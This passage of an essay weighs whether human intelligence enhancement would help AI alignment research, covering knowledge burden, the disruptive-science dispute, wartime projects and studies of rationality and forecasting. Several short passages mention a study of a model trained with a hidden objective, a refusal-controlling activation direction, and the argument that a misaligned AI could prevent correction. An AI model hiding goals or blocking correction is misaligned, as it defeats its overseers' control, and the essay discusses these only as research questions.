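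These studies measured ages, team sizes and field switching, but not how much researchers had to learn. Competition for permanent posts could also lengthen training, and cheaper travel and communication could enlarge teams. Jones's model explains all the patterns together, which is a point in its favour, but other combinations of causes could explain them too.

### More researchers for the same progress

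If each researcher needs longer training and knows a smaller share of the field, research should need more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether it does. (This Jones is the economist Charles Jones.) They defined research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up roughly this pace for decades, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity by this measure has fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing the working paper, puts the decline at 6.8% a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

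Bloom and his co-authors found declines in every industry, product and group of companies they examined. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) describes a similar pattern for whole economies, in which the number of researchers multiplies while productivity growth barely changes. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that applied the method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

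Critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anybody should expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. Chip density doubled about 25 times after the early 1970s, a roughly 33 million-fold increase. The next doubling would therefore add about 33 million times as many components to a given area as the first did, with only 18 times as many researchers. Measured by components added, each researcher's output rose almost two million-fold.

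The criticism is fair, but it does not change the number of researchers that a further doubling requires. The criticism matters more for alignment, where the aim is to solve a set of problems rather than to double something every two years. We can't tell from the semiconductor figures how fast those problems get harder. If they got harder at the same rate as chip design, an enhancement programme that doubled every researcher's output would offset only about ten years of decline in research productivity.

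Bloom and his co-authors also did not identify the cause. In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in the same way as "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy ideas first. Faster learners would help with the burden of knowledge, but overcoming fishing out would require people who are better at having ideas.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded that both had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to replace earlier work. Their measure, the CD index, divides later papers into three groups:

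- *F* papers cite the original paper but none of its references.
- *B* papers cite both the original paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

CD = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*)

If 60 later papers are in the first group and 20 are in each of the other two, the index is 0.4. It ranges from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to +1, for work that displaces it. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Important work can also have a low score. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which gave physicists and chemists a standard way to calculate the properties of materials, scores −0.22.

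*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that Park, Leahey and Funk found a fall of around 90% in the average disruption index between 1945 and 2010. But the number of disruptive papers held steady while the total number of papers grew enormously, according to Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023).

The study's results bear on the burden of knowledge because Physics World suggests the work needed to reach the frontier as one cause of the decline. An early version, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), found that papers were more disruptive when their authors drew on more varied and older work and cited themselves less. This fits the idea that narrow expertise limits originality, although it is only a correlation.

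Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. One such paper raises the average as much as 25 papers that score 0.04. The original data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of 1, but a software bug had left them out of the charts of the score distribution. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers and 100 patents that were listed without references and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Such errors were more common in older records, so the average fell as record-keeping improved. When the papers and patents that scored 1 were removed, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially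 for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics had used a worse database. A fifth of the works in it that Park and colleagues could check were not research, and it included obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Web of Science, the main database in the 2023 study, included 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, and it listed references correctly for 45 of those 48.

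They then reran the analysis using their critics' method. After controlling for works without references, they found that the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. When they removed those works from the critics' own database, the average paper still dropped 15.5 percentile points, about as much as the proportion of women on research teams rose over the period, also measured in percentiles. So the faulty records don't explain the whole decline. But because most papers score close to zero, a decline in percentiles could come from a very small change in the index itself.

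The disruption scores of other groups of papers are equally sensitive to missing references. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined an earlier finding that review articles are less disruptive than the papers they review. Removing the papers without references, which made up less than 2.5% of the sample, reversed the result.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's final title claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, but Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), the lead authors' university, announced that almost all of it disappears. Vincent Ginis, one of the team, added that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline had persisted in its critics' own tests. The Economist concluded that the question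 remains open. Curry and Waltman blame part of the difficulty on Web of Science, whose closed data prevent outsiders from checking the original result.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some use the text of patents, or the rate at which new companies displace old ones, instead of citations. But three of the five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, and they looked for studies that cite four papers on disruptiveness, including their own. Many of the studies also use the same index and databases, so the same errors could affect them. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), however, reports that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

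A more basic objection is that the index may not measure originality. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, examined data from another 2026 study, which had found that older scientists and countries with older scientists produce less disruptive work. The two most disruptive countries in the data were Iraq and Nigeria, where over 55% of papers had a positive score, compared with 27% in China. Larrègue and Gingras think the index partly reflects local citation habits. If so, even a real decline in scores would be weak evidence that scientists have fewer new ideas, and weaker evidence that they have too much to learn. The patent and productivity data are better evidence of a growing burden.

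### Whether higher ability would lighten it

In Jones's model, everyone learns at the same speed, so ability plays no part. If an enhanced person instead learns twice as fast, they can master a field of depth *D* in the time anyone else needs for one of depth *D*/2. They can either finish sooner or learn more.

Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary researcher does specialist training from age 18 to 29, learns a quarter of the field in that time, and works until 65.

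| Learning speed | Age at the frontier, learning a quarter of the field | Extra working years | Share of the field learned by 29 | Team needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29 | – | 25% | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 25.3 | 3.7 | 37.5% | 3 |
| 2 times | 23.5 | 5.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 times | 20.8 | 8.3 | 100% | 1 |

Even someone who learned everything instantly would add only 11 working years, or 31%, to their career. Those years may be worth more than that if ability peaks in youth. Knowing more of the field could bring a larger gain, since one person could combine ideas otherwise spread across several people. How much breadth adds depends on *β*, which nobody has measured for alignment.

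The table also assumes that higher ability makes people learn much faster, but the evidence on this is mixed. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research and put the correlation between general cognitive ability and performance in job training at 0.56, after correcting for range restriction. So abler people tend to learn more in a course of fixed length. The abler students in the Olympiad combinatorics trial also seemed to gain more from teaching.

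In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million records of students using educational software and reached a different conclusion. The students started at widely different levels but improved at very similar rates as they practised each skill. Some of the initial gap might reflect how much they had learned from earlier teaching, so ability could still affect learning. The study suggests that abler students' advantage might come from understanding explanations more quickly rather than from needing less practice.

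Both kinds of data come from job training and ordinary courses. Learning at the frontier of research is different, because no textbook exists and people have to work out which results to trust. Higher ability might help more there than in a classroom, but this is an inference. Higher ability also can't speed up everything, because doctoral programmes have a minimum length in many countries and some experiments take two years no matter who runs them.

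### The burden in alignment

Alignment is a few decades old and most of its literature is recent, so a newcomer has far less to read than a new physicist. In Jones's data, inventors in fields with less prior knowledge to master worked in smaller teams and switched fields more often, but did not start younger. If alignment is similar, its short literature should give researchers broader knowledge but not an earlier start.

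Alignment researchers also need to know more than their field's short literature suggests. A team testing whether a model hides its goals needs machine learning to train and examine the model, computer security to think like an adversary, and philosophy to decide what counts as a goal. Theoretical work adds a lot of mathematics. If each of these four subjects is a quarter of Jones's circle, alignment researchers have little to learn from their own field but a lot from these four. A person who could master two or three of them would be unusually valuable, and faster learning would probably help most with this.

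Alignment has no equivalent of the patent records, so the evidence on how long newcomers take is anecdotal. MATS, a training programme based in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for about ten to twelve weeks, and some newcomers produce publishable work almost at once. One MATS project led to Andy Arditi and colleagues' 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. But the programme selects its participants from many applicants, and most already have several years of technical education. Projects like this one are also experimental. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the central theoretical problems are probably too hard for people of present ability, newcomers to that work can reach the frontier quickly and then get stuck, and learning faster would not help them.

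Studies of neighbouring fields give conflicting evidence on how quickly the knowledge burden is growing. Wu and colleagues list one study that found AI papers becoming more disruptive after 2014 and another that found AI patents becoming less disruptive over two decades. A major new theory could also make much of the existing alignment literature unnecessary, as quantum mechanics did in physics.

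By the time enhanced children grow up, researchers may need more training than they do now. At the rate Jones measured for patents, 25 years would add less than two years of training. Under the illustrative figures above, a child born in 2030 who learned twice as fast as other researchers would reach the frontier in about 2054 instead of 2059. AI tools that explain existing research might also shorten training for both enhanced and ordinary researchers.

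## Wartime projects that gathered elite scientists

Even if enhanced researchers trained quickly, they might have only a few years to solve alignment before AGI arrived. People who think a group of brilliant researchers could succeed in that time often cite three projects from the Second World War. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read secret German messages, and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar.

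| | Manhattan Project | Bletchley Park | MIT Radiation Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1939–1945 | 1940–1945 |
| Peak staff | 125,310 | about 9,000 | about 4,000 |
| Cost | about $2 billion | no reliable total | $107 million |
| Starting point | Physicists had split uranium atoms | Polish mathematicians had already broken the Enigma cipher | Radar existed, and a new British device produced strong microwaves |
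| Test of success | The bomb explodes | The message turns into readable German | The set detects an aircraft |

All three projects gathered outstanding people and succeeded. But they also had generous funding, an enemy to beat and a clear test of success, so we cannot tell from their success alone how much brilliance contributed.

### The atomic bomb

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in December 1938. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), scientists had published over 100 papers on fission by the end of 1939. They knew a chain reaction might release enormous energy, but most assumed a bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium, because only one form, uranium-235, splits easily, and it makes up about 0.7% of the natural metal.

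In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, if someone could separate it out. The true figure is tens of kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry. The British authorities had barred both men from radar research as security risks, so one of the most important ideas behind the bomb came from people excluded from the main scientific war effort.

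A British committee code-named MAUD followed up Frisch and Peierls's calculation and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb could be built before the war ended. It sent its reports to Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, and he locked them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit that August and lobbied Vannevar Bush, the head of American military research. Bush took the case to President Roosevelt in October, about 20 months after the calculation.

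From then on, the work was mostly industrial. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Bush's agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), pursued five methods of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. Its scientists proposed building pilot plants for all five before anyone had proved that they worked. The Chicago reactor that produced the first controlled chain reaction, in December 1942, would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

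Far more people built and ran the factories than designed the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a personnel report to show that employment peaked in June 1944, when at most a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory. He estimates that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945. The figure of over 600,000 in the National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* is close to his count of all hires up to the end of 1946, which may include some people twice. The factory sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford also took most of the money, about 84% of spending by the end of 1945, while Los Alamos and other research took about 8%, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

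Los Alamos also provides the best evidence that concentrating talent helps. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium made in reactors would not work in their simplest design, which fired one piece of metal into another. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Few people had thought seriously about the method before the war. A group that included John von Neumann had it working by July 1945, less than a year after the reorganisation. Without implosion, the Manhattan Project would still have produced uranium bombs using the simpler design, but far fewer bombs overall.

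### Codebreaking and radar

Breaking Germany's ciphers depended on work that few people could have done. The mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the Enigma cipher machine in 1932, and Polish codebreakers shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. At Bletchley, Alan Turing designed a machine called the bombe, which searched for the day's Enigma settings using a guess at part of a message. Gordon Welchman made it much faster. Bill Tutte later deduced the structure of a more complicated cipher machine, the Lorenz, that nobody at Bletchley had seen.

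In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two other codebreakers at Bletchley Park wrote to Winston Churchill that a shortage of about 20 untrained clerks was delaying work on the German navy's messages by at least 12 hours a day. Churchill ordered his staff to give them everything they wanted. Most of the 9,000 or so people who eventually worked for Bletchley ran machines, typed, translated and kept records.

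Bletchley Park's talent was not always enough. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the codebreakers could not read the submarines' messages for ten months. They regained access with the help of codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine.

Radar engineers also began with most of the science they needed. They knew that shorter waves would give a sharper picture and allow antennas small enough for aircraft, but the best American device produced only about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimetres. John Randall and Harry Boot of the University of Birmingham solved the power problem in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron, which produced thousands of watts. A British mission took one to the United States that autumn, and the Radiation Laboratory opened within weeks.

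In 1939, Japanese engineers had already built a device broadly similar to Randall and Boot's, but Japan still fell far behind in radar. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study cites an estimate that Japan had only 5% to 10% of the researchers that a full radar programme needed, and its army and navy ran separate programmes that barely shared information.

The Radiation Laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff and supported research on more than 100 radar systems. Its managers had expected to hand working models to manufacturers. Gross and Sampat explain that this was much harder than they had thought, so companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn the designs, and the laboratory sent scientists to the front to help soldiers use the equipment.

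### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Germany had discovered fission and still had first-rate physicists, including the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg. But it spent only about 8 million Reichsmarks on its nuclear project, roughly a thousandth of the American total, and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Historians and other writers have proposed several explanations:

- **Nazi interference.** Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated the project, blamed political meddling, complacency and scientific mistakes.
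- **Moral reluctance.** Robert Jungk and later Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg and some colleagues did not want Hitler to have a bomb and held back.
- **Bad physics.** Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb would work and greatly overestimated the uranium-235 it needed.
- **A reasonable decision.** Mark Walker argued that the German army concluded in early 1942 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and so never paid for the factories.

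The best evidence on Heisenberg's knowledge comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first doubted the news and suggested that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Within about a week he had given his colleagues a roughly correct explanation of how the bomb worked. This suggests he had never done the calculation carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he knew the answer and hid it.

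Walker's explanation is compatible with the one that blames bad physics, because officials relied partly on physicists' advice. If Germany's physicists had calculated, as Frisch and Peierls did, that a bomb needed only kilograms, the army might have judged its prospects differently. But a correct calculation alone would not have produced a bomb. Britain had the correct calculation and still could not afford to build the factories during the war. By July 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, was warning that Britain would soon have little to offer in a merger with the American project.

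The German physicists also depended on fewer approaches. A mistaken measurement in 1941, probably caused by impure material, led them to reject graphite for their reactors. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which saboteurs and bombers attacked. The Americans could abandon heavy water and centrifuges in 1943 because they had three other methods. Having several groups pursue different methods would give alignment research some protection against one brilliant person's mistake.

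### Talent, money and direction

The successful wartime projects shared so many advantages that comparing them cannot show which advantages caused their success. OSRD's penicillin programme allows a better comparison because the same agency tried two approaches to one problem.

The medical committee of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development asked nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to find a way to make penicillin from simple chemicals. Leading chemists promised results in months. Other companies worked on growing more of the mould that produces penicillin naturally, which was mainly a manufacturing problem. Monthly output of natural penicillin rose about 1,500-fold between December 1943 and June 1945, to nearly 650 billion units. The chemists had still not found a practical synthesis when the agency shut down their programme. John Sheehan of MIT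 found one in 1957.

Gross and Sampat note that unexpected scientific difficulties only partly explain why chemists failed to synthesise penicillin in time. British and American chemists shared too little information and had trouble getting enough penicillin for their tests. They might also have persisted if producing penicillin from mould had failed. Even so, urgency, money and elite staff produced enormous gains in manufacturing but did not produce a method of synthesis in time.

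The wartime record gives different amounts of evidence on each advantage:

- **Talent.** OSRD's leaders found good scientists scarcer than money and ranked projects to decide which would get the best people. By October 1941 its research involved 78% of America's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. The people in charge clearly thought exceptional ability was valuable, but no comparable project used only average scientists, so nobody can measure how much difference it made.
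- **Money.** Britain's failure to build a bomb during the war is good evidence that money and industrial capacity were necessary. The penicillin chemists' failure is evidence that they were not sufficient.
- **Deadlines.** Scientists worked intensely because many had friends and relatives in the armed forces. But Germany and Japan were under the same pressure, and their projects failed.
- **Central direction.** Germany's prototype radar sets were better than almost all of Britain's in 1939, but rival German agencies duplicated work and kept secrets from each other. Britain built a coordinated system first and then overtook Germany technically.
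- **Secrecy.** It kept information from the enemy but also from colleagues, as the reports in Briggs's safe illustrate.

Much of what historians know about OSRD comes from people who ran it. Gross and Sampat advise caution with these accounts, because some of the writers wanted to influence how the government funded science after the war.

Patent data give a more independent view of the money's effects. OSRD spent over $536 million, 90% of it in ten states. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all OSRD-funded inventions to study the places that received the money. The funding helped to create technology clusters, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that a few years of concentrated funding can change where and what people invent for decades. The study can't separate out the effect of the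 scientists' brilliance, because OSRD chose the strongest institutions and its contracts brought money, equipment and people together.

The finding suggests that a large, short alignment programme could leave behind skilled people and institutions even if it missed its main goal. But those skills might also serve capabilities research, since the work OSRD funded proved useful far beyond the war.

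### Whether alignment resembles these problems

James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. OSRD supported some basic work, such as research on fission, but it mostly turned existing knowledge into working technology.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of what physicists knew in 1939, since no agreed theory predicts what goals a trained system will have. Their position might be closer to that of nuclear physicists in 1934. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction the year before, but a Manhattan Project launched in 1934 would have had nothing to build because nobody knew that uranium could split.

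Gathering elite scientists might have led to the discovery of fission sooner. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it without realising. More chemists checking the team's results could have shortened the four years before Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. Gathering able people can therefore help with basic science, but nobody can set a reliable deadline for such a discovery.

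The wartime projects also had tests that exposed wrong answers quickly. A wrong Enigma setting produced gibberish, and a bad radar set failed to detect aircraft. Some alignment work has such tests. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. They have no such check for an objective that emerges by accident, and feedback on whether methods will work for much more capable systems is weaker still.

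Failure in AI alignment could also do more harm. If the first plutonium bomb had failed in the New Mexico desert, the scientists could have tried again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of AI much more capable than people would have to succeed on the first attempt, because a misaligned system could prevent a second. People who expect AI to become more capable gradually, giving developers chances to correct mistakes, find the comparison with wartime engineering more convincing.

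### Gathering people without enhancing them

The physicists at Los Alamos were no more intelligent in 1945 than in 1939. The government had brought them together, given them one problem and paid for whatever they needed. The wartime projects are therefore direct evidence for recruiting and funding able people who already exist, and only indirect evidence for enhancing intelligence. Governments could recruit and fund such people now, without waiting for enhanced children to grow up. Very few of the world's most able people work on alignment, whereas OSRD had involved most of America's top physicists before the country entered the war.

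Supporters of enhancement can reply that recruitment only works on problems that present-day people can solve. The wartime successes can't test this claim, because unenhanced people solved all of those problems. The synthesis of penicillin is a more useful case, because many of the best chemists available failed at it during the war, but an unenhanced chemist succeeded 12 years after the war ended. On some problems, more time can make up for a lack of ability, and a long pause in AI development would give alignment researchers more time whether or not anyone enhanced them.

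The war also gave scientists a shared purpose that drew them away from their own research. Alignment doesn't attract people as strongly, so enhanced people might not choose to work on it either.

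## Tests of judgement, rationality and forecasting

Alignment researchers often can't find out quickly when they are wrong, as the wartime scientists usually could, so they have to judge by reasoning whether a method would still work on a much more capable AI system. Enhancement would help them much less if it gave them more ideas but didn't make them better at judging which ones were right.

### The claim about calibration

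Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhancement would improve both. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on their book's website, they argue that when people today believe they have solved alignment, that belief is poor evidence that they have. They compare such people to alchemists, who could not tell knowing how to make gold from feeling that they knew. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident, even in unfamiliar subjects.

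This is a claim about calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose 1% of the alignment proposals a researcher considers would work, and the researcher accepts 90% of the working proposals and 20% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the researcher accepts 9 that work and 198 that don't, so an accepted proposal has only about a 4% chance of working.

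| Share of faulty proposals the researcher accepts | Chance that an accepted proposal works, if 1% of proposals work | Chance that it works, if 10% of proposals work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |

Enhancement could raise these chances by improving the proposals or by making researchers better at rejecting faulty ones. The evidence on papers, patents and prizes is mostly about the quality of proposals, because other scientists, patent examiners and experiments filter out many of the faulty ones. Research on rationality and forecasting provides better evidence on whether more intelligent people reject more of their own mistakes.

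### Which errors ability reduces

In a well-known test of rationality, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. This is one of three questions in the original Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer.

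Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores on this test predicted how well people avoided other reasoning errors, even after controlling for intelligence. They think intelligence tests miss people's tendency to settle for the answer that takes least effort, which can keep even very good reasoners from checking their answers.

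*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between the two traits in 331 people. The estimate is based on what several tests of each trait had in common, which removes much of the error in any single test. At that correlation, people three SDs above the mean in intelligence would average about 1.6 SDs above it in rationality, and people at seven SDs would average 3.8. These would be large gains, but they assume that raising intelligence would raise rationality as much as the correlation suggests, and that the pattern continues far beyond anyone tested. Some of the rationality tests also had little in common with the others, so a single rationality score leaves out part of what psychologists mean by the word.

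In seven studies reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008), people with higher cognitive ability were just as likely as others to show many of the best-known biases. The wording of a question, an irrelevant number they had just seen, and money already spent influenced their answers just as much. In a further experiment, students with higher ability were better at avoiding a few errors, such as accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true.

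The design of the experiments partly explains the difference. In one example, a disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants reads that a treatment will save 200 of them, and another reads that 400 will die. People like the treatment more in the first version, although the two are equivalent. According to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, this kind of effect is "quite independent of intelligence" when each person sees only one version. When the same person sees both, more intelligent people are more likely to notice that they match. Intelligence seems to help once something signals that there is an inconsistency to look for, and a researcher working on a new problem in alignment may get no such signal.

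Ability may reduce these biases a little without these studies detecting it. Many of the participants were university students, and range restriction weakens correlations among them, as it does among scientists. When each person sees only one version, psychologists can't score anyone's individual bias. They have to check whether the gap between responses to the two versions is smaller among abler people, which takes a large sample.

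### Defending one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence, think up arguments and test ideas in ways that favour what one already believes. It is probably the most important bias for a researcher with a favourite theory. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed many kinds of experiments and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

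In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash. About 78% wanted the United States to ban it. When the dangerous car was an American model and the question was whether Germany should ban it, only 51% said yes. The gap was just as large among the more able students. In 1991, the education researcher David Perkins and his colleagues asked people to list arguments about a public issue. Those with higher IQs gave more arguments for their own side, but no more for the other side. When Roko first proposed enhancement on LessWrong, some readers worried that smarter people would only get better at defending their errors. These results are the best evidence for that worry.

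Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2017 that skill with numbers could widen political disagreement about data. They showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of numbers that suggested the wrong conclusion at a glance. Some read that it came from a skin cream trial, and others that it came from a study of whether banning concealed handguns cut crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream results more accurately. On gun control, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

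Later studies don't support this. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 did not reproduce the main result. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had also argued that experiments like Kahan's don't separate partisanship from reasonable doubt, because a person who already has good reasons to believe that a policy works should be suspicious of a table that contradicts this. Higher ability therefore probably doesn't make people more partisan, but nobody has shown that it makes them much less partisan.

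People also tend to think they are less biased than others, and higher ability does not seem to prevent this. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that abler students were, if anything, slightly more prone to this blind spot. A later study by Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found that it was unrelated to self-reported verbal SAT scores and slightly weaker in people with higher mathematics scores. Benson-Tilsen raises a related risk in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, that people who are always the smartest in the room might become overconfident and stop listening to correction.

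Great scientists have made this kind of mistake too. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. In 1936 Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen submitted a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. When a referee found an error, Einstein angrily withdrew the paper. He later corrected it and published it elsewhere, and physicists detected the waves in 2015. These cases don't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect good calibration only from people beyond Einstein's level. But they hope such people would overcome flaws including rationalising and confirmation bias, and in the existing data similar flaws barely change with ability. Their claim therefore depends on a change that begins above the range of ability psychologists have studied.

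Einstein's referee also shows another way to reject faulty ideas, which is to have independent reviewers check them. Suppose a proposal must convince three reviewers who each accept 90% of working proposals and 20% of faulty ones, and who err independently. If 1% of proposals work, a proposal that all three accept has a 48% chance of working, compared with 4% for one reviewer. A single reviewer would have to accept only 1% of faulty proposals to match that. Independence is hard to achieve because reviewers who share the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same errors.

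### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments test judgement on real events whose outcomes people can't look up. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania helped to lead. It was one of several teams in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and treaties, and could change them until each question closed.

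The project scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = 2 × (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who said 70% for an event that happened scores 0.18, and someone who said 30% scores 0.98. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so accuracy was not mostly luck. People with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought were more accurate. People who had received training, worked in teams, spent longer on each question or updated their forecasts more often were also more accurate.

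In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted who would join the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", about three times as strongly as intelligence did. The ordinary volunteers scored higher on tests of intelligence and knowledge than about 70% of the population, and the superforecasters scored higher than about 80%. On the IQ scale, those percentiles correspond to roughly 108 and 113. Good forecasting evidently doesn't require a score anywhere near 145, though the figures don't show how well people at 145 or above would do.

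The project also randomly assigned forecasters to training and teamwork, so these results are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with ability. Mellers (2014) describes tests of "training, teaming, and tracking", where tracking meant putting the best forecasters together. Tetlock and Gardner report that roughly an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in a team improved it by 23%.

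Other psychologists later reanalysed the first two years with a model that estimates each person's underlying forecasting ability from their choices. Once they controlled for other variables, the benefits of training and teams shrank substantially or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, which makes it hard to separate better judgement from better tactics. Those who updated frequently could also use news that arrived shortly before a question closed, so their better scores partly reflect effort. Researchers trying to predict whether an alignment method will work on future systems have no similar flow of news to update on.

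### Questions that take years to answer

Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, according to Tetlock and Gardner. But in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. He and his colleagues later checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which countries' borders would change. This is evidence that knowledge sometimes helps over long periods, but the study did not compare people by intelligence.

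In 2025 Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, compared survey answers from English people over 50, who had estimated their chances of living to a given age, with official life tables. The errors of the bottom 2.5% on IQ were more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%. An analysis using genetic variants linked to intelligence gave similar results, which makes it less likely that upbringing explains the difference. People get no useful feedback on estimates of their own lifespan, so the study is closer to alignment research than the tournament is. But abler people may simply know more about how long others live, which life tables already record, and there is no similar record of which alignment methods work.

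In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament to improve long-term forecasts through debate. For months, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Afterwards, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute's 2025 follow-up found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on questions that had already closed, and that people's accuracy on those questions was unrelated to their views on long-term risk, so the closed questions could not show which group was right about that risk.

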